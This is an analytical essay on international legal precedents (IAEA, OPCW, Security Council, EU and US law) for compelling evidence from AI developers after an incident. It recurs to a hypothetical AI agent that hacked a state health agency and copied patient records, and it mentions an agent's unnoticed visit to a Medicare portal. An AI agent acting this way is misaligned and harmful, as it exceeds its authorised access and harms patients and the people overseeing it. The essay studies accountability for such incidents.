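On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China, which can both veto any action by the Council, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the step "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In October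 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By mid-November the IAEA was asking for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

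The United States kept more control over inspections on its own soil from the start. Because it has nuclear weapons, the NPT doesn't oblige it to accept safeguards, and it admits the IAEA voluntarily. As of 2013, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule let special inspections extend to additional places only where the commission itself found access necessary. The US government would probably want a similar rule for its AI laboratories.

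### Challenge inspections and managed access

The members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, accepted something much closer to a right of search. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

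The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and record the vehicles that leave. This makes sense for a chemical plant, because tanks are hard to move and residues are hard to remove completely. But a developer could delete many logs in those four and a half days without inspectors at the exits noticing. An AI version would need an order to preserve data that took effect as soon as the request arrived.

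Once inspectors are inside, the state can use *managed access* to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's Verification Annex allows it to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. The state can also take account of its constitutional rules on searches, so the United States can require a warrant. But a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. For example, a state that won't open a container might let inspectors test the air around it.

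This is probably the convention's most useful idea for AI. In the three-state case, State A could refuse to hand over the model's weights or the transcripts of unrelated customers. It would then have to give the inspectors another way to find out why the agent broke into the health agency, perhaps by running the same version on the same task in front of them. The rule would need adapting, because logging off the computers hides little that a chemical inspector needs but would hide nearly everything an AI investigator had come to see.

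OPCW inspectors can examine any documents and records they consider relevant, and they have an express right to interview a site's staff. A representative of the inspected state sits in and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the inspectors submit the question to the state in writing. If the state still refuses, the only direct consequence is that the inspectors can record the refusal in their report. Staff have no duty to answer, and they have to speak in front of an official who may be the person they are worried about.

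No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments that accused others of breaking it have used less intrusive procedures. After the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to test samples in England. In 2021, after the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, 45 members put formal questions to Russia, which responded largely with questions of its own.

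The power to demand an inspection may deter cheating, though nobody can measure that. But a government that uses the power has to disclose some of its intelligence to justify the demand, and if inspectors find nothing, the government will be embarrassed and may face a retaliatory request. States might hesitate for the same reasons to demand an inspection of another country's leading AI company, so an incident body would do better if its own staff could start an inspection.

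### Who may name the attacker

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of the UN and the OPCW to identify the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in late 2017, and it closed.

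Britain and its allies then took the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, where every OPCW member has a vote and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the conference decided, by 82 votes to 24, that the OPCW's staff should identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The staff formed the Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

Russia and others argued that the conference could not vote to give the OPCW the task of attributing blame. The convention has no clause on attribution, and they held that only the Security Council could assign blame. They argued that states that wanted the OPCW to do so should amend the convention, and a single vote against an amendment can defeat it. On this view, the majority had bypassed a safeguard that every state relied on when it joined.

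Supporters replied that the convention bans the use of chemical weapons and instructs the conference to oversee its implementation, promote its purpose and take measures to ensure compliance, which the conference can hardly do without knowing who broke the rules. They could also cite the Verification Annex, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to include in their report any information they come across that might identify the origin of the weapons.

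The reply seems the better argument, although the clause in the annex covers what inspectors happen to find, not a team set up to look for it. The WHO's question to the ICJ about the legality of nuclear weapons concerned a subject that belonged to other parts of the UN, whereas the use of chemical weapons is the OPCW's central concern. More importantly, the new team needed no new power over anyone. Its findings are not convictions, and the vote created no new penalty for a state that ignored it.

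Syria ignored it and refused to admit the team. The investigators worked from witness interviews, samples, satellite images and munition fragments. In April 2020 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Members of an AI incident body could probably vote in the same way to have its staff name the developer responsible for an incident. A vote to make that developer produce its transcripts would impose a new duty on a non-member, which would make Russia's argument much stronger.

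### Unconditional access in Iraq

Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to act without the consent of the state concerned. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. Under Article 103, UN members' duty to carry out the Council's decisions overrides their obligations under other treaties.

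Resolution 687, which set the terms for ending the Gulf War in April 1991, provided that Iraq "shall unconditionally accept" the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It created a special commission to inspect them and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq could not export oil freely until it complied. After Iraq hid equipment, the Council passed resolution 707 that August, which demanded access to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors chose.

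The inspectors got results that no treaty body had achieved. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. In September 1991 one team found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in a building in Baghdad. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days to get the documents back, but had to let the team leave with the papers.

People were much harder to reach. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation between veterans of the inspections, one of them recalls that Iraq at first sent briefed spokesmen who didn't fully understand the subject. He thought that even under resolution 687 nobody could easily force an individual to talk. Iraqi officials apologised to him repeatedly because one man didn't want to meet him, and when the man eventually came, he berated the inspector for the whole meeting. A colleague describes a centrifuge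 design that some of the world's best experts could not understand. He says Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and the explanation took five minutes.

The inspectors also depended on luck. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq released hundreds of thousands of pages it had been hiding and admitted far more about its biological weapons. The veterans say their real progress on the centrifuges began then, more than four years after the Council had ordered Iraq to disclose everything.

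The inspectors left Iraq in 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 sent them back with broader powers. It required Iraq to give them "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview. They could choose where to hold interviews, exclude Iraqi officials, and take witnesses and their families abroad. They could also seize documents and take them out of the country without being searched.

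Washington pressed the inspectors to question scientists abroad, according to Gulf News, but they never did. In early 2003 the IAEA was still working out how to obtain the scientists' consent, how to protect them, and whether another country would give them asylum. One veteran later doubted that interviews abroad would have helped, because the scientists would still have had family in Iraq. On 7 March 2003 Blix, who by then led the other inspectors, told the Council that 38 people had been asked for private interviews and ten had accepted on his terms. Seven of the ten had accepted in the previous week, while an invasion force waited in Kuwait.

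The IAEA reported the same day that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the inspectors had been broadly right. But even with unlimited access, they couldn't quickly prove that no such programme or weapons existed, and the American government didn't believe them.

### The Hariri investigation

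The Security Council's closest precedent for investigating a single event is its inquiry into the bombing in Beirut on 14 February 2005 that killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 other people. In April, with Lebanon's agreement, the Council adopted resolution 1595, which set up a commission to help the Lebanese authorities find those responsible. The commission had a right to all the evidence the authorities held, and could collect its own and interview "all officials and other persons in Lebanon". The resolution only called on other states to cooperate.

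Much of the suspicion fell on Syria, which had troops in Lebanon at the time. That October the commission's head, Detlev Mehlis, reported that Syria had not cooperated properly. The Council responded with resolution 1636, this time under Chapter VII. The resolution required Syria to cooperate "fully and unconditionally" and to detain anyone the commission suspected. The commission could decide where and how to interview Syrians, and suspects faced travel bans and asset freezes.

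Syria still negotiated over where its officials would be questioned. Mehlis wanted to question them in Lebanon, but Syria objected, and he interviewed five of them at the UN's offices in Vienna that December. Without the resolution, he might not have seen them at all. In April 2006 his successor, Serge Brammertz, met President Bashar al-Assad in Damascus.

The commission's strong mandate also did harm. Lebanon detained four of its own generals in 2005 on the commission's recommendation and held them without charge for nearly four years. In 2009 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the Council had created to try the case, ordered their release because there was not enough evidence to hold them. By then, one of the witnesses against Syria had recanted on Syrian television.

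The most useful evidence came from phone companies, whose records showed which mobile phones in Lebanon had called each other, when, and near which masts. The records revealed groups of phones that had followed Hariri. Defence lawyers objected that no judge had authorised the transfer of the records, but the tribunal's appeal judges upheld the transfer in 2015. This may be the best precedent for an AI incident body, because an international investigation obtained bulk records about private users in a cooperative state. The tribunal convicted a member of Hezbollah, Salim Ayyash, in 2020, and two more men on appeal in 2022. All three were tried in their absence because nobody had handed them over.

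The treaties and resolutions differ most in whom investigators may question:

| Source of the power | What investigators may see | What they may take | Whom they may question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Agreed points and the required records | Duplicate samples | Nobody, as of right |
| Additional Protocol | More places, at short notice | Environmental samples | Nobody, as of right |
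| OPCW challenge inspection | Any place a member names, under managed access | Samples, and photographs that the host takes | The site's staff, with an official present |
| Iraq, resolutions 687 and 1441 | Any place or record | Documents and equipment | Anyone, in private, inside or outside Iraq |
| Lebanon and Syria, resolutions 1595 and 1636 | All relevant evidence the authorities hold | Documents and physical evidence | Anyone in Lebanon, and Syrians at a place the commission chooses |

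None of these treaties or mandates sets a penalty for an individual who stays silent. The Security Council can bind a government, but the government still has to find the witness and provide access to the premises.

### The veto

The Security Council could in theory treat a serious AI incident as a threat to the peace, order State A to hand over the developer's transcripts, and freeze the company's assets if it didn't. This would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the United States could veto an order about OpenAI, and China could veto one about DeepSeek.

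Either might let a mild resolution pass, and both would probably vote for action against a criminal group that ran a dangerous model. But they are unlikely to give foreign investigators the right to read the internal records of a company they regard as a strategic asset. They wouldn't often need to veto, since other members seldom press for a vote they know they will lose.

Goldschmidt proposed a way round this for nuclear cases. The Council would commit in advance to adopt a binding resolution whenever the IAEA found a state in breach and asked for wider access. The resolution would include access to individuals and would expire once the agency was satisfied. The Council has never agreed to this. Even if it did, it would still have to vote on each case, so a permanent member could go back on its promise.

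The Council once set up a procedure in which a veto could not protect the state under sanctions. Under resolution 2231 of 2015, its old sanctions resolutions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the resolutions returned that September, although Russia and China dispute that they did. The resolutions oblige Iran to give the IAEA more information than the Additional Protocol does, as New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* explains, but Iran has not complied.

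A similar clause for AI would require the United States and China to agree in advance to give up the protection of their vetoes. The Council might more easily order State B to hand over the machine and network logs that the cloud company keeps there if State B had no veto and no permanent member would use one on its behalf. But an American developer could ask Washington to block that order too.

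## Grounds on which a developer or a state may refuse

Even if states give the incident body a valid power to compel, and no veto or missing statute blocks its use, a developer could still resist a particular demand on grounds that most legal systems recognise. Its home state would have its own grounds for refusing. If the founding instrument did not address these grounds, national judges, mostly in the developer's home state, would have to settle each one.

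### Trade secrets

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect information that is secret, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's model weights, training data and unpublished safety tests would normally qualify. But the article protects companies against rivals who obtain a secret dishonestly, and doesn't entitle a company to withhold the secret from an investigator with a legal power to see it. National courts usually order the company to produce the document and restrict who may read it.

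The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1994, when it held that SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had to give the European Commission its contract to buy gas from Statoil of Norway. SEP had refused because it feared that the Commission would pass the contract to Dutch officials, who had an interest in Gasunie, a rival gas supplier partly owned by the state. The court held that SEP could claim business secrecy later, if the Commission decided to pass the contract on, because the duty to produce a document "does not necessarily mean that it can be transmitted" (judgment as reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database).

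A developer would have the same fear about an incident body, since some member governments would want to promote their own AI companies. The body could address this fear by making a separate decision, open to appeal, before showing a developer's documents to any government.

Model weights need stricter treatment, because anyone who copies them can run the model, and no later penalty would undo the theft. Investigators can usually run the model on the developer's own machines instead of taking a copy, under something like the managed access that chemical inspectors accept. Unpublished safety tests may describe ways around a model's safeguards that still work, so the body should be able to read the tests at once but hold back publication until the developer has fixed the fault. When asked for training data, a developer may worry more about copyright lawsuits than about competitors, and trade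 secret law doesn't protect it from those lawsuits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality that AI negotiators could copy. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the director-general can waive the immunity of anyone who commits a serious breach. But under the annex, the organisation itself is not liable when its staff leak information. Developers would reasonably object to that clause, and an incident body would probably need insurance or a compensation fund to persuade them.

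### Self-incrimination

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects anyone facing a criminal charge from having to testify against themselves or confess, but courts have given companies much less protection.

The leading European case concerned Orkem, a French chemicals company that the European Commission suspected of fixing prices. The Commission sent it a questionnaire under a regulation that let officials obtain "all necessary information" from companies. Orkem argued that it didn't have to give evidence against itself. The Court of Justice (1989) ruled that a company must supply the facts it knows and the documents it has, even if they help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission can't force it to give answers that might amount to admitting the breach, because proving the breach is the Commission's job. The Court applied the same reasoning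 that day to Solvay, another chemicals company.

The case note *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)* explains that officials could ask about the circumstances of meetings between producers and the capacity in which people had attended. They could not ask for details of "every step or concerted measure" that the companies had considered or taken to support price rises, because answering would mean admitting that the companies had acted together.

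The Court of First Instance considered this limit again in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). The Commission had asked the German steelmaker for the dates and places of its meetings with competitors, the names of attendees, their travel documents, and any minutes. Where the company couldn't find the papers, it had to describe the purpose of the meeting and what the participants had decided. The court refused to recognise an absolute right of silence for companies, but held that the Commission could not compel answers to the questions about purpose and decisions.

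If the same rule applied to the agent that broke into State C's health agency, officials could demand the logs, the test results, and the names of those who approved the run. They could not ask which safety duties the developer had neglected. "Why did you release the agent after it had done this in testing?" would probably also go too far, although it's the question State C most wants answered. A developer couldn't use the rule to withhold the agent's reasoning transcripts, because the transcripts already exist as documents and a model's account of what it did isn't a confession by the company.

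The Court of Justice limited the Commission's questions because the Commission's task was to prove a breach and punish it. An incident body that only explained what had happened would have no breach to prove, so it could argue that the limit didn't apply to its own questions. The argument would fail if the body gave the answers to regulators who could impose fines.

Under EU law, engineers have a stronger right to silence than their employer. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), an Italian accused of insider dealing had postponed his interview with the market regulator and then declined to answer its questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that individuals may stay silent if their answers could establish criminal liability, or liability for an administrative penalty that is criminal in nature, but may not refuse to attend or use delaying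 tactics. It also held that the rules for companies in cartel cases don't apply to individuals, as eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* explains.

*The European Court of Justice recognizes the right to silence of individuals*, a note by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo, points out that employees, whose right to silence is wider than their employer's, might use it to benefit the company. A developer could hand over its files, as it must, while every engineer who understood them stayed silent.

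American law makes nearly the same distinction between records and testimony. The Fifth Amendment gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him. The employee can still refuse to give testimony that would incriminate him. A prosecutor can overcome that refusal by guaranteeing that nobody will use the testimony, or anything learned from it, against him.

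An incident body could require engineers to answer questions but bar the use of their answers to prosecute them. This would remove an engineer's reason for staying silent while still allowing the answers to be used against the company. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had questioned Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, under a law that punished silence. The European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated his right to a fair trial by using his answers to convict him. Saunders had not complained about the questioning itself.

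Compelled testimony can undermine a later prosecution. In 2017 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Rabobank traders for manipulating Libor, an important interest rate. A British regulator had compelled the traders to answer questions, and a crucial prosecution witness had read the transcripts. If an incident body compelled an engineer to answer questions and circulated her answers widely, it could ruin a later criminal case in the United States in the same way. The body would have to keep its interview transcripts from prosecutors and their witnesses.

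The guarantee would also have to cover every member state. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that fear of prosecution abroad doesn't entitle a witness in the United States to stay silent. An engineer in California might therefore have to answer even if State C wanted to charge her under its hacking laws.

Developers may also try to protect their own account of an incident by having a law firm commission it, since most countries protect confidential communications with a lawyer. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to report on the cause. In 2020 an American judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work and would have commissioned a similar report without the lawsuits.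 A treaty could adopt the judge's test and require developers to write a technical report after every serious incident, so that they couldn't claim to have prepared it only for their lawyers.

### Evidence given for safety

A witness who is willing to testify may still want to know how her evidence will be used afterwards. Under Annex 13, the aviation rules on accident inquiries, the sole purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Standard 5.12 therefore restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and investigators' analysis for any other purpose. A state may release them only if a designated authority finds that the benefit of release outweighs the harm to the current inquiry and future ones.

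In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, in southern England, and killed eleven people. Sussex police, who were investigating the pilot, Andrew Hill, asked the High Court for material from the air accident investigators. In 2016 the judges let the police have cockpit footage but refused them Hill's statements to the investigators. They reasoned that people would stop speaking frankly to investigators if the police could read their statements.

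The argument for protection is strongest for a witness like Hill, because only the pilot could describe what he had been thinking, and a pilot who expects to go to prison will follow his lawyer's advice and keep quiet. The engineer who set up an agent's run is in much the same position, particularly if her employer has already dismissed colleagues for talking to outsiders.

The rule can also shield a company from the people it has harmed. State C's patients might learn from the incident body's report that the developer had ignored a warning, but be unable to use the report in court. Under a similar rule in American law, no part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident's probable cause is admissible in a lawsuit for damages.

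Air accident victims can usually win compensation without this evidence. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline can't contest its liability to an injured passenger, or to the family of one who died, for roughly the first $200,000 of proven loss. British law makes an aircraft's owner liable to people on the ground without proof of negligence. Patients whose records an AI agent copied would have no comparable rule in most countries, so they would need the evidence far more.

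The courts also have a workable distinction between evidence an inquiry creates and evidence it only collects. The American safety board's factual reports, unlike its conclusions about cause, can be used in court. An incident body could protect its own drafts and what witnesses told it, while victims could still demand the agent's logs, the reasoning transcripts and the company's messages from the developer through the ordinary courts. The protection should belong to the engineer who testifies, not to the company, because the company's documents don't become less candid when a victim may read them.

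### National security

Governments object on national security grounds more often than companies do, and some treaties let them judge for themselves whether those grounds apply. Article 72 of the Rome Statute applies when a state believes that disclosing information would harm its national security. It also covers a witness who refuses to answer for that reason, but only if the state concerned confirms the objection. Under this rule, an engineer at an AI company couldn't refuse to answer on national security grounds merely because her employer had a defence contract.

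The article then requires the state to try to resolve the problem with the ICC. The prosecutor can narrow the request, or the judges can decide whether the evidence is relevant and whether they could get it elsewhere. The state can offer a summary or a redacted version, or ask for a closed hearing without the other side. If these steps fail, the state must normally give specific reasons for refusing.

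When a state refuses the ICC's request for cooperation, the judges can ask for further talks, draw an inference about the missing fact, or report the state to the court's members or, if the Security Council referred the case, to the Council. They can't order disclosure in that situation, but they may in others, for example when the court already holds the evidence.

The Yugoslavia tribunal had faced the same problem in the Blaškić case, and in 1999 its judges added Rule 54 bis to its rules of procedure. Under the rule, a state could ask to argue its objection in a closed session, without the party seeking the documents. It could submit redacted copies with a signed explanation from a senior official, and the judges could arrange to return the originals and keep no transcript of the hearing.

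The tribunal used these measures to get the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which controlled the army, for the trial of Slobodan Milošević. Serbia and Montenegro handed them over on condition that parts remained secret. This helped keep those parts from Bosnia, which was suing the same state for genocide at the ICJ. Bosnia asked the ICJ to call for them, but the judges declined because they already had a large amount of evidence from the tribunal. In 2007 they ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it. Geoffrey Nice, who had led the Milošević prosecution, later said that Serbia had wanted the secrecy partly to protect itself in that lawsuit.

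A broad national security exception would be more damaging for AI than for war crimes, because governments may treat the whole model as a security matter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government cited national security for its June directive on Anthropic's models. State A could use the same reasoning to withhold everything the incident body needed with one letter.

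The AI treaty could require a minister to sign the objection, identify the documents it covers and offer a substitute for each. A small panel of judges with security clearance could then read the disputed documents in State A. If State A also refused this review, the body should be able to publish the refusal and draw an inference about the missing facts, as the ICC can.

### Immunity and conflicting orders

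A developer might also object that the incident body couldn't protect the developer's evidence if others subpoenaed it. Paul Volcker's inquiry into the Oil-for-Food Programme ran into this problem in 2005. Robert Parton, a former FBI agent who had worked on the part of the inquiry that concerned Kofi Annan, resigned that April, reportedly because he thought its findings were too lenient on Annan. He had kept boxes of documents, which a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed.

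Parton complied with the first subpoena before the UN could stop him. Two more congressional panels then subpoenaed him, and the UN went to a federal court in Washington. It relied on the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the United States had joined in 1970. The convention makes the UN's documents "inviolable" wherever they are and lets experts on UN missions keep their immunity for official acts after they leave. Volcker warned that disclosure could endanger witnesses. In May the judge temporarily barred Parton from handing over anything else, which gave the two sides time to negotiate. The courts seem never to have settled whether the immunity outweighed a congressional subpoena.

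By then, one committee had documents from an inquiry that had promised some witnesses confidentiality. An AI incident body would need the same immunity written into its treaty, covering former staff and outside contractors as well as current employees. The body should also forbid staff to keep copies of documents, a rule that might have prevented the dispute.

One country may order a developer to produce records that another country's law forbids it to hand over. A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, forbids people to supply economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers cited it when Americans injured in a crash in Iowa demanded their files. The US Supreme Court held that the law didn't prevent American judges from ordering disclosure. French prosecutors have seldom enforced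 the law, but in 2007 France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for an American case.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 is a more serious obstacle because it requires organisations in China to get official approval before giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. An incident body may be neither, but a Chinese developer would be unwise to hand over its logs on that basis.

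The French law makes an exception for treaties, so if France joined the incident body, the founding treaty could remove the conflict between that law and the body's demands. China could give general approval for disclosures to the body when it ratified the treaty. Without such an exception or approval, a developer could truthfully object that complying would be an offence.

### When the home state steps in

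In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico. The institute, a government body created in 2023, tests new models before their release by agreement with the companies. An unnamed official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first, and gave the companies' nationality as a reason.

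Anthropic appeared to comply. It didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. The institute still had some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

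On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision and that the companies could again give Britain early access. The report credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Neither the Trump administration nor the two companies immediately commented when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reports give no written terms for the reversal, so it's unclear whether American officials still expect to test each model first.

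LBC called the September measure a ban, but the other accounts describe a request. The difference would matter to an incident body because a developer could reasonably cite a binding order from its own government as grounds for withholding records, whereas complying with a request is the developer's choice to accommodate Washington. The June directive was an order, although export specialists doubted its legal basis because customers use the models remotely rather than having them shipped abroad, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

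An order and a request may be hard to tell apart in practice. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported over the summer that the companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners for their cybersecurity models, while a White House official insisted that taking part was voluntary. A company that expects a binding order if it refuses a request will usually treat the request as an order.

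Britain had no legal remedy against the American request because its institute relies on the companies' goodwill. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute in that position "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would help Britain with models on sale there, but a developer could still keep an unreleased model in its home country.

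An incident body's treaty could require members not to obstruct a developer's reply, by law or by informal pressure. A member that wanted to review the records first could have a fixed period to do so, perhaps two weeks, after which the developer would have to send them. The developer would also have to tell the body about any government request to withhold evidence. None of this would bind the United States unless it joined the treaty.

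### Records that no longer exist

A developer that has deleted its agent logs doesn't need a legal ground for refusing to produce them, but the deletion itself may be wrongful, depending on when and why it happened. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed large quantities of documents about its client Enron in 2001, as American regulators began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The justices noted that companies commonly have policies for destroying old documents and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

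It is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to impede a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started. But the offence covers only matters within the jurisdiction of American agencies, so a developer that wiped its logs to obstruct an international body might not commit it unless an American agency was also likely to investigate.

The duty to keep evidence has to apply before anyone asks for it. In January 2024, an Alaska Airlines jet lost a panel in flight. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and because nobody switched it off in time, it recorded over the crucial part of the flight. That May, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that hold 25 hours.

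Developers would have to keep the logs of AI agents for much longer. OpenAI didn't discover its agent's June visit to the Medicare portal until August, so a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping records of an agent's commands and reasoning.

Longer retention reduces users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, and the obligation to keep new data ended that September. An incident body could avoid most of this conflict by requiring long retention only for records of agents that can act on outside systems and of the developer's own tests. For ordinary users' conversations, it could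 order the developer to stop deletion only after an incident had come to light, and only for the accounts involved.

Old model versions are easier to keep. Even a very large model's weights usually fit on a few terabytes, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly and of future models in significant internal use. But developers change an agent's instructions, tools and connecting software far more often than the weights, so they would have to save the whole setup after each change, or at least keep a record detailed enough to rebuild it.

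## What an AI treaty would have to say

A treaty that let an incident body compel evidence would have to state the power, require members to write it into their own law, and settle the grounds for refusal, which developers and governments would otherwise argue over in court. No AI treaty does this yet, and the two that governments have signed would be of almost no use to an investigator. Researchers have drafted much stronger treaties, but mainly to stop companies from building dangerous systems rather than to find out why an agent went wrong.

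### What the existing texts let a body demand

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. Article 24 requires each member to report to a conference of the members, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. The conference has no right to see a company's records or call witnesses. Article 26 requires each member to have independent bodies that oversee compliance at home, but the member decides what those bodies can do. Article 3 lets each member choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use.

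The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had fewer than five ratifications in the autumn of 2025. Even if it has since entered into force, it would give State C little more than a forum to ask how State A supervises its developers.

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam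 and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

Official and press accounts of the agreement describe WAICO's aims, such as widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and ethical AI (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026), but mention no power to investigate incidents or demand anything from a company. If the agreement's articles contain no such power, the general aim of promoting "global governance" would not create one, for the reasons the ICJ gave the World Health Organization in 1996.

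A week after the signing, *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argued that such an organisation should run incident reporting and set binding safety standards for civilian AI. It recommended a framework treaty followed by protocols, so that states could add duties as they agreed on them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would ban the development of superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters call it an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. Article IV would require states to report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) before it began, and to prohibit runs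 above 10²⁴. The new International Superintelligence Agency would receive the training code, supervised access to the data, and, on request, copies of the model. It could forbid the run or order a pause.

Under Article X, the agency could also demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours. A majority of its 15-member council would have to approve, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. The inspected state would have a say in which inspectors came. If the council found that a state had broken the treaty, it could call for sanctions or require the state to give up hardware. As a last resort, Article XII would let other states attack the hardware.

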